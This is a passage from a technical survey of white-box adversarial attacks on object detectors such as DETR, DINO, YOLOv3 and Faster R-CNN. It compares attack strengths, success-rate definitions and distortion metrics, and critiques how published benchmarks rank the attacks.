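As long as $A$ is positive, $P$ moves in the same direction as it would without the map. $A$ grows where the current change already raises the loss and shrinks where it works against the attack. Take two pixels that should both become brighter, with current changes of +0.010 and −0.010. A step of 0.008 brings them to +0.018 and −0.002. If the multipliers move to 1.1 and 0.9, the image changes by +0.0198 and −0.0018, so the useful change gets larger and the harmful one smaller. The projection still stops every pixel at 0.031. (The published equations add the gradients while the pseudocode subtracts them, so anyone rewriting AFOG has to check the sign of the loss.)

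Yahn and colleagues ran AFOG with and without the map. The map lowered the mAP after the attack by a relative 15.1% on average, with the largest reduction, 30.6%, on DINO with an InternImage backbone. AFOG reduces that detector's mAP from 56.9 to 7.3. Without the map, it would have fallen to roughly 10, so ordinary gradient steps cause most of the drop.

The map can also highlight the wrong area. In one failed attack on DETR-R50, it highlighted a distant person at the edge of the picture more than the main subject. False detections filled that area, but the detector still boxed the main subject correctly. In another failed attack, the map did not highlight a fire hydrant at all.

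### Three modes on twelve detectors

AFOG's basic mode is untargeted, and two variants change the target list. The vanishing variant, AFOG-V, uses an empty list and moves the detector's output towards it, as TOG does.

The fabrication mode, AFOG-F, takes every prediction on the clean image, however unlikely, sets its score to 1, and moves the output towards that list. If a slot gives a patch of sky a 0.05 probability of being a bird, the target probability becomes 1. With a cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the "bird" logit is 0.05 − 1 = −0.95, compared with −0.05 for a class that already has a probability of 0.95. AFOG-F thus gives the most weight to doubtful predictions, whereas TOG's fabrication loss favours boxes that already score highly. AFOG-F's list also includes the real objects, so the loss doesn't suppress them. In one example, false boxes covered the image, but the person in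 the middle still had a correct box.

Yahn and colleagues ran all three modes on COCO images. The table gives mAP.

| Detector | Clean | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR-R50 | 42.1 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| DETR-R101 | 43.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 11.3 |
| Deformable DETR | 44.5 | 4.8 | 1.5 | 7.1 |
| AlignDETR | 51.4 | 18.1 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| DETA | 62.9 | 25.6 | 3.7 | 4.3 |
| DINO, ResNet-50 | 49.2 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 6.3 |
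| DINO, ViTDet | 54.9 | 3.8 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
| DINO, ConvNeXt | 55.4 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 3.1 |
| DINO, Swin-L | 56.8 | 7.3 | 2.4 | 8.6 |
| DINO, InternImage | 56.9 | 7.3 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| DINO, FocalNet | 58.5 | 7.3 | 2.5 | 5.1 |
| DINO, EVA | 62.1 | 12.2 | 4.1 | 8.7 |

Seven of the twelve detectors are versions of DINO with different backbones, so the test covers fewer than twelve distinct designs. No detector keeps more than 12% of its clean mAP under the attack mode that damages it most. These results are for white-box attacks, and resizing the altered image weakens AFOG.

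Testing with only one attack goal can give a misleading ranking of detectors by robustness. Under the untargeted attack, AlignDETR keeps 35% of its mAP and DETR-R50 keeps 10%. Under the vanishing attack, AlignDETR keeps only 3% and DETR-R50 keeps 11%, and the gap is wider still under the fabrication attack. DETA follows the same pattern as AlignDETR, keeping 41% under the untargeted attack and 6% under the vanishing attack.

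Missed objects also count as a success for an untargeted attack, so every image that AFOG-V produced for AlignDETR was also a valid solution for the untargeted mode, which had the same budget and the same ten steps. The untargeted search failed to find anything as damaging, so its score of 18.1 reflects the limits of the search more than the robustness of AlignDETR. Training may explain this failure. AlignDETR and DETA both changed how DETR matches predictions to objects, and AlignDETR also changed the class loss, which could give the untargeted attack poorer gradients. Yahn and colleagues did not test this explanation.

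### A ranking built from other papers

Yahn and colleagues also compare AFOG with eleven earlier attacks. On DETR-R50, AFOG produces the lowest mAP, 4.1. The next lowest is 6.0, from GARSDC, which needs more than 3,000 iterations. On Swin-L, AFOG reduces mAP to 7.3, while the next best attack reduces it to 42.3. The claim that AFOG outperforms existing attacks by up to 83% comes from this Swin-L result.

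Yahn and colleagues copied the results for the other attacks from earlier papers. For seven of the eleven, the attack images were computed on a surrogate model, while AFOG had the weights of the detector under test. The 42.3 is for one of these seven and comes from *Gradient-guided hierarchical feature attack for object detector* (2024), which tested how well attacks transfer across nine detectors and also supplied the figures for DAG, RAP, UEA and an attack called RAD. The 83% thus mostly measures the advantage of having the weights. However, most of the rivals had a larger budget than AFOG and could change each pixel value by up to 0.063, twice AFOG's limit.

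The figure for Lovisotto and colleagues' attack is even harder to compare. Its mAP of 21.0 on DETR-R50 comes from the visible corner patch after 1,000 steps, on 100 images for which the clean mAP was 53.0 instead of 42.1. The same patch method reduced DETR-R101 to an mAP of 2.1, lower than AFOG's 5.2, but the comparison has no column for that detector. Nguyen and colleagues warn that published results don't support a fair ranking of attacks because they differ in their detectors, test images, metrics and limits.

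The ordinary ten-step attack in Nazeri and colleagues' study is a better comparison for AFOG. It had full access and a slightly larger budget than AFOG, and it reduced DETR-R50's score to 7.0, lower than nine of the ten earlier results that Yahn and colleagues list for that detector. AFOG's real lead on DETR-R50 is probably closer to 3 points than to the 17 or more that separate it from most of those earlier results.

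The transformer comparison omits TOG, although TOG could be run on these detectors because its update rule needs only a loss and a gradient. AFOG without its map is close to TOG's untargeted attack with a random start, so TOG would probably trail the full AFOG by roughly the 15% that the map adds on average. Yahn and colleagues do include TOG's published scores for convolutional detectors, and there the two attacks are about even. TOG is stronger on YOLOv3, reducing its score to 0.56 compared with 2.28 for AFOG, while AFOG leads by less than half a point on SSD300 and Faster R-CNN.

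### Attacking the encoder's attention

Yahn and colleagues examined attacks on DETR and found that the successful ones disrupted the structure of the encoder's attention. For instance, a token on an elephant stopped attending to the rest of the animal. The failed attacks left this structure intact. AFOG disrupts attention only as a side effect of raising the detection loss. *Corrupting Attention* (Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues, August 2026) presents an attack whose goal is to disrupt attention.

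Their attack first runs the clean image through the detector and selects the tokens inside boxes that score above 0.5. For each token, it takes the row of attention logits in the last encoder layer and constructs a corrupted version as the target. It then uses projected gradient steps to reduce the mean squared difference between the actual logits and the target, with no detection loss and with the same budget and number of steps as AFOG.

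The table shows the four kinds of target for a token that attends to four others. The clean logits are 4, 1, 0 and −1, which give attention weights of 0.930, 0.046, 0.017 and 0.006. The last two columns give the mAP in the experiments.

| Target | Logits in the example | Attention weights | DETR-R50 | DINO, Swin-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dispersion (all equal) | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 each | 0.97 | 4.73 |
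| re-ranking (order reversed) | 0, 3, 4, 5 | 0.004, 0.090, 0.244, 0.662 | 1.28 | 1.44 |
| peak suppression (peak moved to the least relevant token) | −1, −1, −1, 4 | 0.007, 0.007, 0.007, 0.980 | 2.48 | 1.59 |
| permutation (random shuffle) | 0, 4, −1, 1 | 0.017, 0.930, 0.006, 0.046 | 2.58 | 9.22 |

With random noise of the same size, the two detectors scored 39.9 and 56.2. For deformable attention, the attack applies the same targets to the weights of the few points that each token attends to.

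The attack targets logits because softmax weakens the gradient as a weight approaches 1. The derivative of a weight with respect to its own logit is $A(1-A)$, which is 0.065 for a weight of 0.93 and 0.001 for a weight of 0.999. When Jayasundara and colleagues targeted the weights instead, dispersion left DETR-R50 with a score of 7.96, compared with 0.97 when they targeted the logits. Lovisotto and colleagues had already designed their patch loss to avoid this problem. The choice of layer mattered less. Attacking one of the first five encoder layers left a score between 2.57 and 7.36, and attacking all six together was no better than attacking the last.

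On DETR, the new attack is clearly stronger than AFOG, doing more damage with a quarter of AFOG's budget or half its steps. On DINO, the claim to have set a new record is weaker, because Jayasundara and colleagues compare their results only with untargeted AFOG. They tested dispersion on DINO with six backbones, and AFOG-V's published scores are lower on all six, for example 1.5 against 4.18 with ResNet-50 and 4.1 against 11.56 with EVA. Re-ranking beats AFOG-V on Swin-L, scoring 1.44 against 2.4, but they don't report it for any other version of DINO. They also reprint most of AFOG's table of earlier attacks, so the uncontrolled ranking now appears in a second paper.

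Jayasundara and colleagues argue that attention itself is the weakness, because attacks with four very different targets all ruin detection. But the gradient runs from the logits back through the backbone, and the altered image changes the values $v_s$ as well as the attention weights, so the detector might fail because its features are damaged, regardless of the attention. They did not try restoring the clean attention weights while keeping the altered values, which would separate the two explanations. The corner patch is better evidence that an attack can work through attention, because it leaves the objects' own pixels unchanged and Lovisotto and colleagues traced its effect to the single token under the patch.

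The encoder attack's loss, like those of DAG, RAP and UEA, doesn't specify which kind of error the detector should make, which limits the attack's usefulness in a suite. Jayasundara and colleagues report only mAP, so their results don't show how often objects disappeared, changed class or multiplied.

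## Measuring what an attack did and what it cost

A tester needs separate counts to find out how often an attack made objects disappear, change class or multiply. Chow and colleagues define a success rate for each of TOG's three targeted goals by comparing the detector's output on the altered image with its output on the clean one.

### A success rate for each goal

Let $D$ be the set of test images, $\hat{O}(x)$ the final list of detections on a clean image $x$, and $\hat{O}(x')$ the list on the altered image. The success rate for vanishing is

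$$\text{ASR}_{\text{vanish}} = \frac{\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{\hat{o} \in \hat{O}(x)} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{no } \hat{o}' \in \hat{O}(x') \text{ has } \text{IoU}(\hat{o}, \hat{o}') \ge t\right]}{\sum_{x \in D} |\hat{O}(x)|}$$

where $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In words, it is the share of clean detections that no box in the new output overlaps by at least $t$. The class names play no part, so a stop sign that becomes an umbrella in the same place has not vanished. A false box that happens to land where a person used to be also prevents the person from counting as vanished.

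The clean detections serve as the true objects, so the tester needs no annotations, and objects that the detector missed before the attack don't count as successes for the attack. But false detections on the clean image also count as objects. In the worked example with four stop signs, the detector returned five boxes, of which three were correct. An attack that removed only the two false boxes would have a success rate of 40%, even though it improved the output.

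For fabrication, the unit is the image instead of the object:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{fabricate}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}\left[|\hat{O}(x')| > |\hat{O}(x)|\right]$$

A fabrication attack counts as successful if it increases the total number of detections, even by one. An image that goes from four detections to five therefore counts the same as one that goes from four to 400, and a duplicate box on a real object counts as a fabricated one. An attack that hides three real objects and adds two false ones fails because the total has gone down. *DisPatch* (2025), which presents a defence against adversarial patches, uses a stricter rule that requires the false box to have a confidence above 0.3 and an IoU of 0.1 with the patch. This excludes errors elsewhere in the image, but it doesn't help with an attack that alters every pixel.

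For mislabelling, $T(c)$ is the class that the attacker wants in place of class $c$:

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{mislabel}} = \frac{\sum_{x \in D}\sum_{\hat{o} \in \hat{O}(x)} \mathbb{1}\left[\text{some } \hat{o}' \in \hat{O}(x') \text{ has } \text{IoU}(\hat{o}, \hat{o}') \ge t \text{ and class } T(c_{\hat{o}})\right]}{\sum_{x \in D} |\hat{O}(x)|}$$

The misdetection rate uses the same formula but counts any wrong class. Subtracting the success rate from it gives the share of objects that received a wrong label the attacker did not choose. This share grew when TOG targeted the least likely class.

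Other papers use "attack success rate" for different quantities. Suppose an attack hides two of the four objects in an image, one of them a person. Chow and colleagues' formula gives 50%. *DETOUR* (2026), which describes a backdoor attack (one that plants a hidden trigger in the detector during training), counts global disappearance only if the detector finds none of the objects, so its rate is 0%. Xu and colleagues require only one person to disappear, so their rate is 100%. For targeted mislabelling, *DETOUR* has the looser rule, since it counts the whole image as a success if one object gets the target label.

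Two mislabelling attacks that recur in benchmarks, CAA and EBAD, target one chosen object per image. Cai, Xie and colleagues (2021) introduced CAA in *Context-Aware Transfer Attacks for Object Detection*. CAA also relabels or adds other objects so that the scene fits the false label. Cai, Tan and Asif (2023) introduced EBAD in *Ensemble-based Blackbox Attacks on Dense Prediction*. Both papers count a success if the detector reports the target class in a box whose IoU with the chosen object is above 0.3, a looser match than the usual 0.5. *Zero-Query Transfer Attacks on Context-Aware Object Detectors* (2022) adds a second condition, that the altered scene must pass a check for objects that don't normally occur together. This condition could greatly lower an attack's success rate even if the detector's output for the chosen object stays the same.

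### Finding objects and naming them

Winter and colleagues wanted measures that they could apply to every attack, whatever its goal, and added two to the usual mAP. The first, $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$, is the average precision after merging all classes into one. A stop sign that the detector calls an umbrella still counts as correct if the box is in the right place. The second is the classification success ratio (CSR):

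$$\text{CSR} = \frac{\sum_{c=1}^{C} TP_c}{N_{GT}}$$

Here $N_{GT}$ is the number of true objects in the test set, $C$ is the number of classes, and $TP_c$ is the number of objects of class $c$ that the detector both located and classified correctly. For each true object, the calculation checks the class of the highest-scoring box that overlaps it sufficiently.

CSR can differ from recall over all objects, although Winter and colleagues describe the two as equivalent. NMS works class by class, so after an attack a stop sign may have one box labelled "umbrella" with a score of 0.90 and another labelled "stop sign" with a score of 0.60. Ordinary recall counts the sign as found, but CSR uses only the higher-scoring box and counts an error.

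The new measures reveal differences between attacks that mAP does not, as in these results for YOLOv3. OSFD, the attack in the fourth row, distorts the backbone's features in and around objects.

| Attack | mAP | AP_loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 75.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| CAA, ε = 30 | 6.0 | 38.1 | 27.6 |
| EBAD, ε = 30 | 19.3 | 64.1 | 42.0 |
| OSFD | 6.6 | 5.2 | 25.6 |
| Phantom Sponges | 63.7 | 71.6 | 76.0 |

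CAA and OSFD reduce mAP equally, but the detector keeps almost half of its $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ under CAA and almost none under OSFD. EBAD mostly changes the predicted class labels and leaves the boxes where they were.

Missed objects lower CSR as much as misnamed ones, because its denominator is all true objects, so it does not measure classification "independent of localization failures" as it is supposed to. OSFD's CSR of 25.6 could come from a detector that found about a quarter of the objects and named them all correctly, or from one that found them all and misnamed about three quarters. $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ can't distinguish these cases, because missed objects and high-scoring false boxes both reduce it. Dividing by the number of objects found would isolate the naming errors, though the result would be uninformative about an attack that left only a handful of objects to name.

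### Four objects, five outcomes

Take a street image with a person, a car, a stop sign and a bicycle. On the clean image the detector draws four correct boxes, with scores between 0.80 and 0.95, and its confidence threshold is 0.5. Five attacks then have these effects:

- Vanishing: the person and the stop sign disappear.
- Fabrication with high scores: one false box appears for each of the four classes, away from the real objects, with a score of 0.99.
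- Fabrication with low scores: the same false boxes appear, but with a score of 0.60.
- Mislabelling: the attack aims to turn everything into an umbrella. The person and the stop sign become umbrellas, the bicycle becomes a kite, and the car keeps its name.
- Untargeted: the person disappears, the stop sign becomes an umbrella, and a false car appears with a score of 0.99.

The table treats this image as the whole test set and averages mAP over its four classes.

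| Outcome | Boxes | Vanished | More boxes than before? | Target label | Any wrong label | mAP | AP_loc | CSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 4 | 0% | no | – | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| vanishing | 2 | 50% | no | – | 0% | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| fabrication, high scores | 8 | 0% | yes | – | 0% | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| fabrication, low scores | 8 | 0% | yes | – | 0% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| mislabelling | 4 | 0% | no | 50% | 75% | 25 | 100 | 25 |
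| untargeted | 4 | 25% | no | – | 25% | 38 | 56 | 50 |

In the first fabrication case, each class has a false box ranked first and the correct box ranked second, so precision at full recall and AP are both 1/2. Vanishing gives the same mAP and $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$. Only CSR and the direct counts differ between the two attacks.

The vanishing row also shows the problem with CSR, which falls to 50% even though the detector labelled both remaining objects correctly. If the denominator were the number of objects found, the ratio would be 100% for vanishing, 25% for mislabelling and 67% for the untargeted attack.

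The untargeted attack fabricated a car, but its fabrication success is zero because the detector also missed a person, which left the total at four. A tester can avoid this by matching boxes to true objects and counting the unmatched ones instead of comparing totals.

### What a ranking leaves out

Fabricating low-scoring boxes leaves all three of Winter and colleagues' measures at 100, even though half the detector's boxes are false. As in the earlier stop sign example, AP ignores false boxes that rank behind the last correct one. *Beyond mAP* (2022) and *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (2021) both describe this weakness. Duplicates can go unpenalized in the same way. In a test from *Probabilistic Object Detection* (2018), a detector repeatedly reported one object with perfectly placed boxes at full confidence, and mAP ignored every box after the first.

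Winter and colleagues expect $\text{AP}_{\text{loc}}$ to be particularly sensitive to fabrication, but Phantom Sponges lowered it only from 79.6 to 71.6 on YOLOv3. This is probably because many of the phantoms rank below the real detections in confidence.

The people who run a detector see its output at one threshold, and AP gives no guidance on where to set it, as *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018) points out. In the low-scoring case above, a system with a threshold of 0.5 shows four phantoms and one with a threshold of 0.7 shows none, yet both have an mAP of 100. mAP can also fail to reflect vanished objects. If an attack halved every score in the street image, the order would stay the same, and an evaluation that kept low-scoring boxes would still report an mAP of 100, even though the detector would report nothing at a threshold of 0.5.

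Conversely, a low mAP can overstate an attack's success. *BadDet+* (2026) re-examines UBA, an earlier backdoor attack meant to make objects disappear, whose evaluation relied on mAP. On Faster R-CNN, UBA reduced mAP to 3.75 but made the object disappear in only 44% of attacks. On another detector, FCOS, mAP was 4.89 and the success rate was 29%. *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) argues that, in driving, redundant or imprecise boxes can lower mAP even though the detector still does its job.

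One remedy is to count detections over a range of thresholds. When Chow and colleagues did this, TOG's vanishing attack lowered the count at every threshold, its fabrication attack raised it sharply, and its mislabelling attack left it almost unchanged. Another remedy is to report missed objects and false boxes directly. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (2026), which studies detectors for radar images, reports both alongside mAP. Its patch made the detector miss 41% of the objects and report about one false box per image.

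"False positive rate" is a less useful name for the second count, because the term has two meanings. Winter and colleagues divide false detections by all detections, which gives 50% in both fabrication rows. Nguyen and colleagues divide by false positives plus true negatives. In object detection, a true negative would be a place where the detector correctly reported nothing, and an image has no definite number of such places.

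### How large is the change?

The other half of the result is the price the attacker paid, starting with the size of the change to the image. If $\delta_i$ is the change to the $i$-th value, the three common norms are

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_0 = \text{number of } i \text{ with } \delta_i \neq 0$$

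Which of two attacks changes an image less can depend on the norm used to measure the change. Suppose an image has 100 values, and one attack changes a single value by 50 while another changes all of them by 5. The first change has an L0 of 1 and an L-infinity of 50, and the second has an L0 of 100 and an L-infinity of 5. Both have an L2 of 50.

L2 also depends on how the tester scales it. Chow and colleagues divide it by the number of pixels, which makes larger images look less altered because L2 grows only with the square root of the number of values. In thousandths, they report 0.120 for TOG on SSD300, 0.083 on YOLOv3, 0.070 on SSD512 and 0.058 on Faster R-CNN. All four figures correspond to a root-mean-square change of about 0.02 per colour value, even though the figure for Faster R-CNN is about half that for SSD300.

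Norms take no account of where in the picture the change falls. Structural similarity (SSIM) does so to some extent. For one colour channel it is

$$\text{SSIM}(x, x') = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{x'} + \kappa_1)(2\sigma_{xx'} + \kappa_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{x'}^2 + \kappa_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{x'}^2 + \kappa_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean, $\sigma^2$ the variance, $\sigma_{xx'}$ the covariance of the two images, and $\kappa_1$ and $\kappa_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1. Software usually computes it in small windows and averages the results. Suppose an attack adds noise with a variance of 25 that leaves the mean unchanged and is unrelated to the picture. In a smooth patch of sky with a variance of 100, SSIM falls to about 200/225, or 0.89. In a leafy hedge with a variance of 2,500 it is 5,000/5,025, or 0.995. The same noise costs more where people would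 notice it more easily.

RAP can therefore look worse than TOG on one measure and better on the rest. The table compares untargeted attacks on Faster R-CNN on these measures. Pixel values range from 0 to 1, and L0 is the share of pixels changed.

| Attack | L∞ | L0 | SSIM | Total time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | 0.031 | 0.976 | 0.862 | 1.68 s |
| UEA | 0.343 | 0.959 | 0.652 | 0.17 s |
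| RAP | 0.082 | 0.531 | 0.994 | 4.04 s |
| DAG | 0.024 | 0.493 | 0.999 | 7.99 s |

RAP's largest pixel change is more than twice TOG's, but RAP leaves nearly half the pixels unchanged and keeps the image as a whole much closer to the original.

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) replaces pixels with the features of a neural network. *GreedyPixel* (2025) writes it as

$$\text{LPIPS}(x, y) = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w} w_l \left\lVert \hat{\phi}_l(x)_{h,w} - \hat{\phi}_l(y)_{h,w}\right\rVert_2^2$$

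Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) estimates how different the attacked image looks from the original. It passes both images through a pretrained network and, at each layer $l$, compares their normalised features $\hat{\phi}_l$ at every position in a feature map of height $H_l$ and width $W_l$. The weights $w_l$ on the feature differences are learned from human judgements of similarity. A score of 0 means no measured difference, and higher scores mean larger differences.

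*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that LPIPS matches human judgements of similarity better than pixel norms or SSIM do, but that adversarial changes can fool it. Winter and colleagues observed informally that attacks with an average LPIPS below 0.2 were hardly visible, while those above 0.3 left visible flaws. *RAID* (2025), a set of altered images for testing detectors of AI-generated pictures, has an average LPIPS of 0.09 at an L-infinity of 8 levels, 0.24 at 16 and 0.40 at 32. Its documentation does not describe even the 8-level images as imperceptible, because a low LPIPS shows only that the measured distortion is small.

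Averages can mislead in two other ways. CAA at its stronger setting has a mean LPIPS of 0.31, but the standard deviation is 0.13, so some images look nearly clean and others badly damaged. And if a tester averages distortion only over successful attacks, the averages for two settings may cover different images. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) therefore repeats its comparisons on the images where both settings succeeded.

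### One symbol, several meanings

Most papers state the size of an attack as a single number, ε, but Winter and colleagues found that its meaning varies between papers. They measured the finished images on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Attack | Stated ε | Measured L∞ | L2 | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBAD | 10 | 10.0 | 4,224 | 0.11 |
| EBAD | 30 | 30.0 | 12,339 | 0.40 |
| EBAD | 50 | 50.0 | 20,282 | 0.62 |
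| CAA | 10 | 43.5 | 4,797 | 0.13 |
| CAA | 30 | 56.1 | 9,464 | 0.31 |
| OSFD (computed on YOLOv3) | 5 | 7.0 | 8,256 | 0.20 |

In EBAD, ε limits the total change, which a projection enforces after every step. In CAA, ε is the size of a single step, and the steps add up, so at ε = 10 CAA's largest change is more than four times EBAD's. The CAA paper is inconsistent about this, because Cai and colleagues call ε the step size in their update rule but list 10, 20 and 30 as L-infinity budgets in their results. Ding, Chen and colleagues state a maximum of 5 levels for OSFD in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion*, but the measured change is 7.

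Measuring L-infinity after the attack removes the confusion over ε but still ranks the attacks badly. OSFD has the smallest L-infinity in the benchmark, but its LPIPS, given as 0.19 in Winter and colleagues' discussion, is nearly twice the 0.11 of EBAD at ε = 10. CAA at ε = 30 has a larger L-infinity than EBAD at ε = 50 but half the LPIPS. L2 follows LPIPS more closely, and Winter and colleagues suggest it might be a better limit for attacks. The match is imperfect, since Phantom Sponges has a slightly higher L2 than CAA at ε = 30 (9,746) but a lower LPIPS (0.23).

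The comparison between OSFD and EBAD is also flawed, because OSFD's distortion figures come from two different versions of each image. OSFD enlarges each image before attacking it. Winter and colleagues measured L-infinity at the enlarged size, but shrank the image back before computing L2, SSIM and LPIPS. The L2 figure shows the mismatch. PASCAL VOC images are at most 500 pixels on a side, so each has at most 750,000 colour values. If none of them changed by more than 7, L2 could not exceed 7 × √750,000, or about 6,060. The measured average is 8,256, so the final images must contain changes larger than 7.

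Some of OSFD's LPIPS of 0.19 may come from the resizing rather than the attack. In *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026), cropping two pixels from an image and resizing it gave an LPIPS of 0.074 with no attack, slightly more than the 0.067 from an adversarial change of 8 levels. Measuring the LPIPS of clean images put through OSFD's resizing steps would show how much of the 0.19 to subtract. The general point about L-infinity does not depend on OSFD, because CAA and EBAD also support it.

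### Time

On the same graphics card, EBAD took an average of 17 seconds per image, OSFD 44 and CAA 84. At those rates, the 4,952 test images of PASCAL VOC 2007 would take about 23, 61 and 116 hours. In the experiments of Chow and colleagues, which used a different card, TOG's untargeted attack on YOLOv3 took 0.98 seconds per image, so the full set would take less than an hour and a half.

Attack times from different papers are hard to compare because hardware, image size, stopping rules and code quality all affect them. Chow and colleagues measured 8 seconds per image for DAG, including the detector's own running time, and Wei and colleagues measured 9.3. Nguyen and colleagues cite an evaluation in which DAG, RAP and Daedalus took between one minute and more than ten.

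The number of times an attack queries the detector does not depend on hardware. DAG and RAP need 50 to 100 queries per image, and Daedalus needs more than 600. But this count can leave out work done on other models. Cai and colleagues limit EBAD to between 5 and 20 queries to the target, but the attack runs a new optimisation on its surrogate models before each one. A low query count matters to an attacker who fears being noticed, whereas for a tester with full access, every gradient step adds to the computation, whichever model it runs on.

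## What the suites find with full access to the model

A tester who has a detector's weights can compute every attack in a suite directly on that detector. The scores depend on many choices besides the attack, so a white-box evaluation has to settle them in advance:

1. Choose one set of weights and measure its mAP on clean images. The name of the architecture is not enough. The clean mAP of SSD300 was 78.09 in *TOG* in April 2020 and 76.11 three months later, and Nguyen and colleagues point out that software libraries supply different weights for the same architecture and sometimes update them.
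2. Fix the test images and the way the software resizes them. Chow and colleagues used whole test sets and padded each image to keep the objects' proportions.
3. Set one perturbation budget, step size and number of steps for all goals.
4. Fix the confidence threshold and the IoU limit for NMS.
5. Run every goal on every image, with random noise of the same size as a control. When Nguyen and colleagues added noise of up to 10 levels, 26 detectors lost between 2% and 6% of their mAP.
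6. Report each goal separately, giving the mAP before and after the attack and the success rate for that goal.

### TOG in July 2020

Chow and colleagues followed most of these steps with six trained detectors, five on PASCAL VOC and one on COCO. They did not test noise as a control, and they gave success rates only for mislabelling. The table shows the mAP after each attack, with at most ten iterations and a perturbation budget of 0.031.

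| Detector | Clean | Untargeted | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling, most likely class | Mislabelling, least likely class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), VOC | 83.43 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 3.15 | 2.80 |
| YOLOv3 (MobileNetV1), VOC | 71.84 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 2.67 | 1.60 |
| SSD300, VOC | 76.11 | 0.86 | 5.54 | 0.57 | 2.53 | 1.44 |
| SSD512, VOC | 79.83 | 0.74 | 6.23 | 0.50 | 2.53 | 1.20 |
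| Faster R-CNN, VOC | 67.37 | 2.64 | 0.14 | 1.24 | 2.14 | 1.44 |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet53), COCO | 54.16 | 3.52 | 0.41 | 1.46 | 5.43 | 0.76 |

None of these detectors had any defence, and every attack lowered the average score across classes by at least 90% from its clean value. On YOLOv3 with MobileNetV1, every targeted attack brought the average precision of each of the 20 classes close to zero.

The two versions of SSD are the main exception. SSD300 keeps 5.54 points under the vanishing attack, about ten times as much as under fabrication, and SSD512 behaves the same way. Chow and colleagues don't explain this, but the confidence threshold may be part of the reason. If their SSD models used the original threshold of 0.01, an attack would have to lower the logit of a box scored 0.9 by 6.8 to remove it, compared with 1.35 at Faster R-CNN's default threshold of 0.70.

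The mAP also penalizes high-scoring false boxes more than real objects left with low scores, so the gap between 5.54 and 0.57 doesn't prove that SSD300 resists one attack ten times better than the other.

Among the VOC detectors, Faster R-CNN has the highest score under the untargeted attack and the lowest under the vanishing attack, so its ranking depends on which attack a tester runs.

The mislabelling columns are hard to interpret without the success rates. The scores in the last column are low because the detector gave nearly every object a wrong label, though it gave fewer than 80% of them the label the attacker chose.

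### Four attacks on Faster R-CNN

Chow and colleagues could compare TOG with DAG, RAP and UEA only on Faster R-CNN, because those three attacks need region proposals. They ran TOG in its untargeted mode, since the other three don't aim for a particular failure. The detector's mAP on clean images was 67.37. In the table, L2 distortion is divided by the number of pixels and given in thousandths, and the time includes running the detector.

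| Attack | mAP after attack | Steps | L∞ | L2 | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG | 2.64 | 10 | 0.031 | 0.058 | 1.68 s |
| DAG | 3.56 | more than 30 | 0.024 | 0.002 | 7.99 s |
| RAP | 4.78 | more than 30 | 0.082 | 0.010 | 4.04 s |
| UEA | 18.07 | one pass through a generator | 0.343 | 0.191 | 0.17 s |

TOG lowers mAP the most, and Chow and colleagues call it the most powerful of the four attacks. But the attacks weren't held to the same distortion limit. TOG's L2 distortion is nearly 30 times DAG's, and its advantage is less than one point. DAG stops as soon as the detector misclassifies all the target proposals, so it adds no further distortion. If an attacker needs the change to be hard to see, DAG has the better result.

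Even the order of TOG and DAG is uncertain. Chow and colleagues give DAG a score of 3.56 in their main comparison but 2.84 in a test of different image sizes, although the detector and resolution are the same. They don't explain the difference, which is almost as large as TOG's lead in the main comparison.

UEA's poor score has another cause, the resizing of its images. Its generator produced images of 300 by 300 pixels, which Chow and colleagues enlarged to 600 by 600, Faster R-CNN's input size. When they ran the detector at 300 by 300, UEA reduced its mAP to 3.86. The comparison therefore shows that enlarging the images weakens UEA, but it is weak evidence of how well the method works at its own resolution. In their original test, Wei and colleagues found that UEA and DAG were equally effective against Faster R-CNN.

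The times are also hard to compare, since TOG finished sooner than RAP only because it was allowed fewer steps. Excluding the final run of the detector, TOG took 1.54 seconds for ten steps, or about 0.15 seconds per step. RAP took 3.90 seconds for more than 30 steps, or less than 0.13 seconds per step.

A better comparison would run each attack at several distortion limits, with enough steps for its score to level off, and plot the remaining mAP against the distortion. One attack would be clearly stronger only if its curve lay below the others at every level of distortion. If the curves crossed, which attack was stronger would depend on how much distortion was allowed.

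### The same attacks in newer software

In an evaluation published in *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems* in May 2025, Nguyen and colleagues tried to compare attacks under equal conditions. They allowed every attack at most ten steps and limited attacks that alter the whole image to changes of 10 levels out of 255. They used the 5,000 validation images of COCO 2017 and pretrained weights from MMDetection, a widely used library of detectors.

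They tested the five methods whose code they could get to work: TOG, EBAD, CAA (which they call CAT, for "context-aware transfer") and two patch attacks, DPatch and DPAttack. The patch attacks can change a pixel by any amount. The table gives the mAP at an IoU of 0.5 for attacks computed using only the tested detector.

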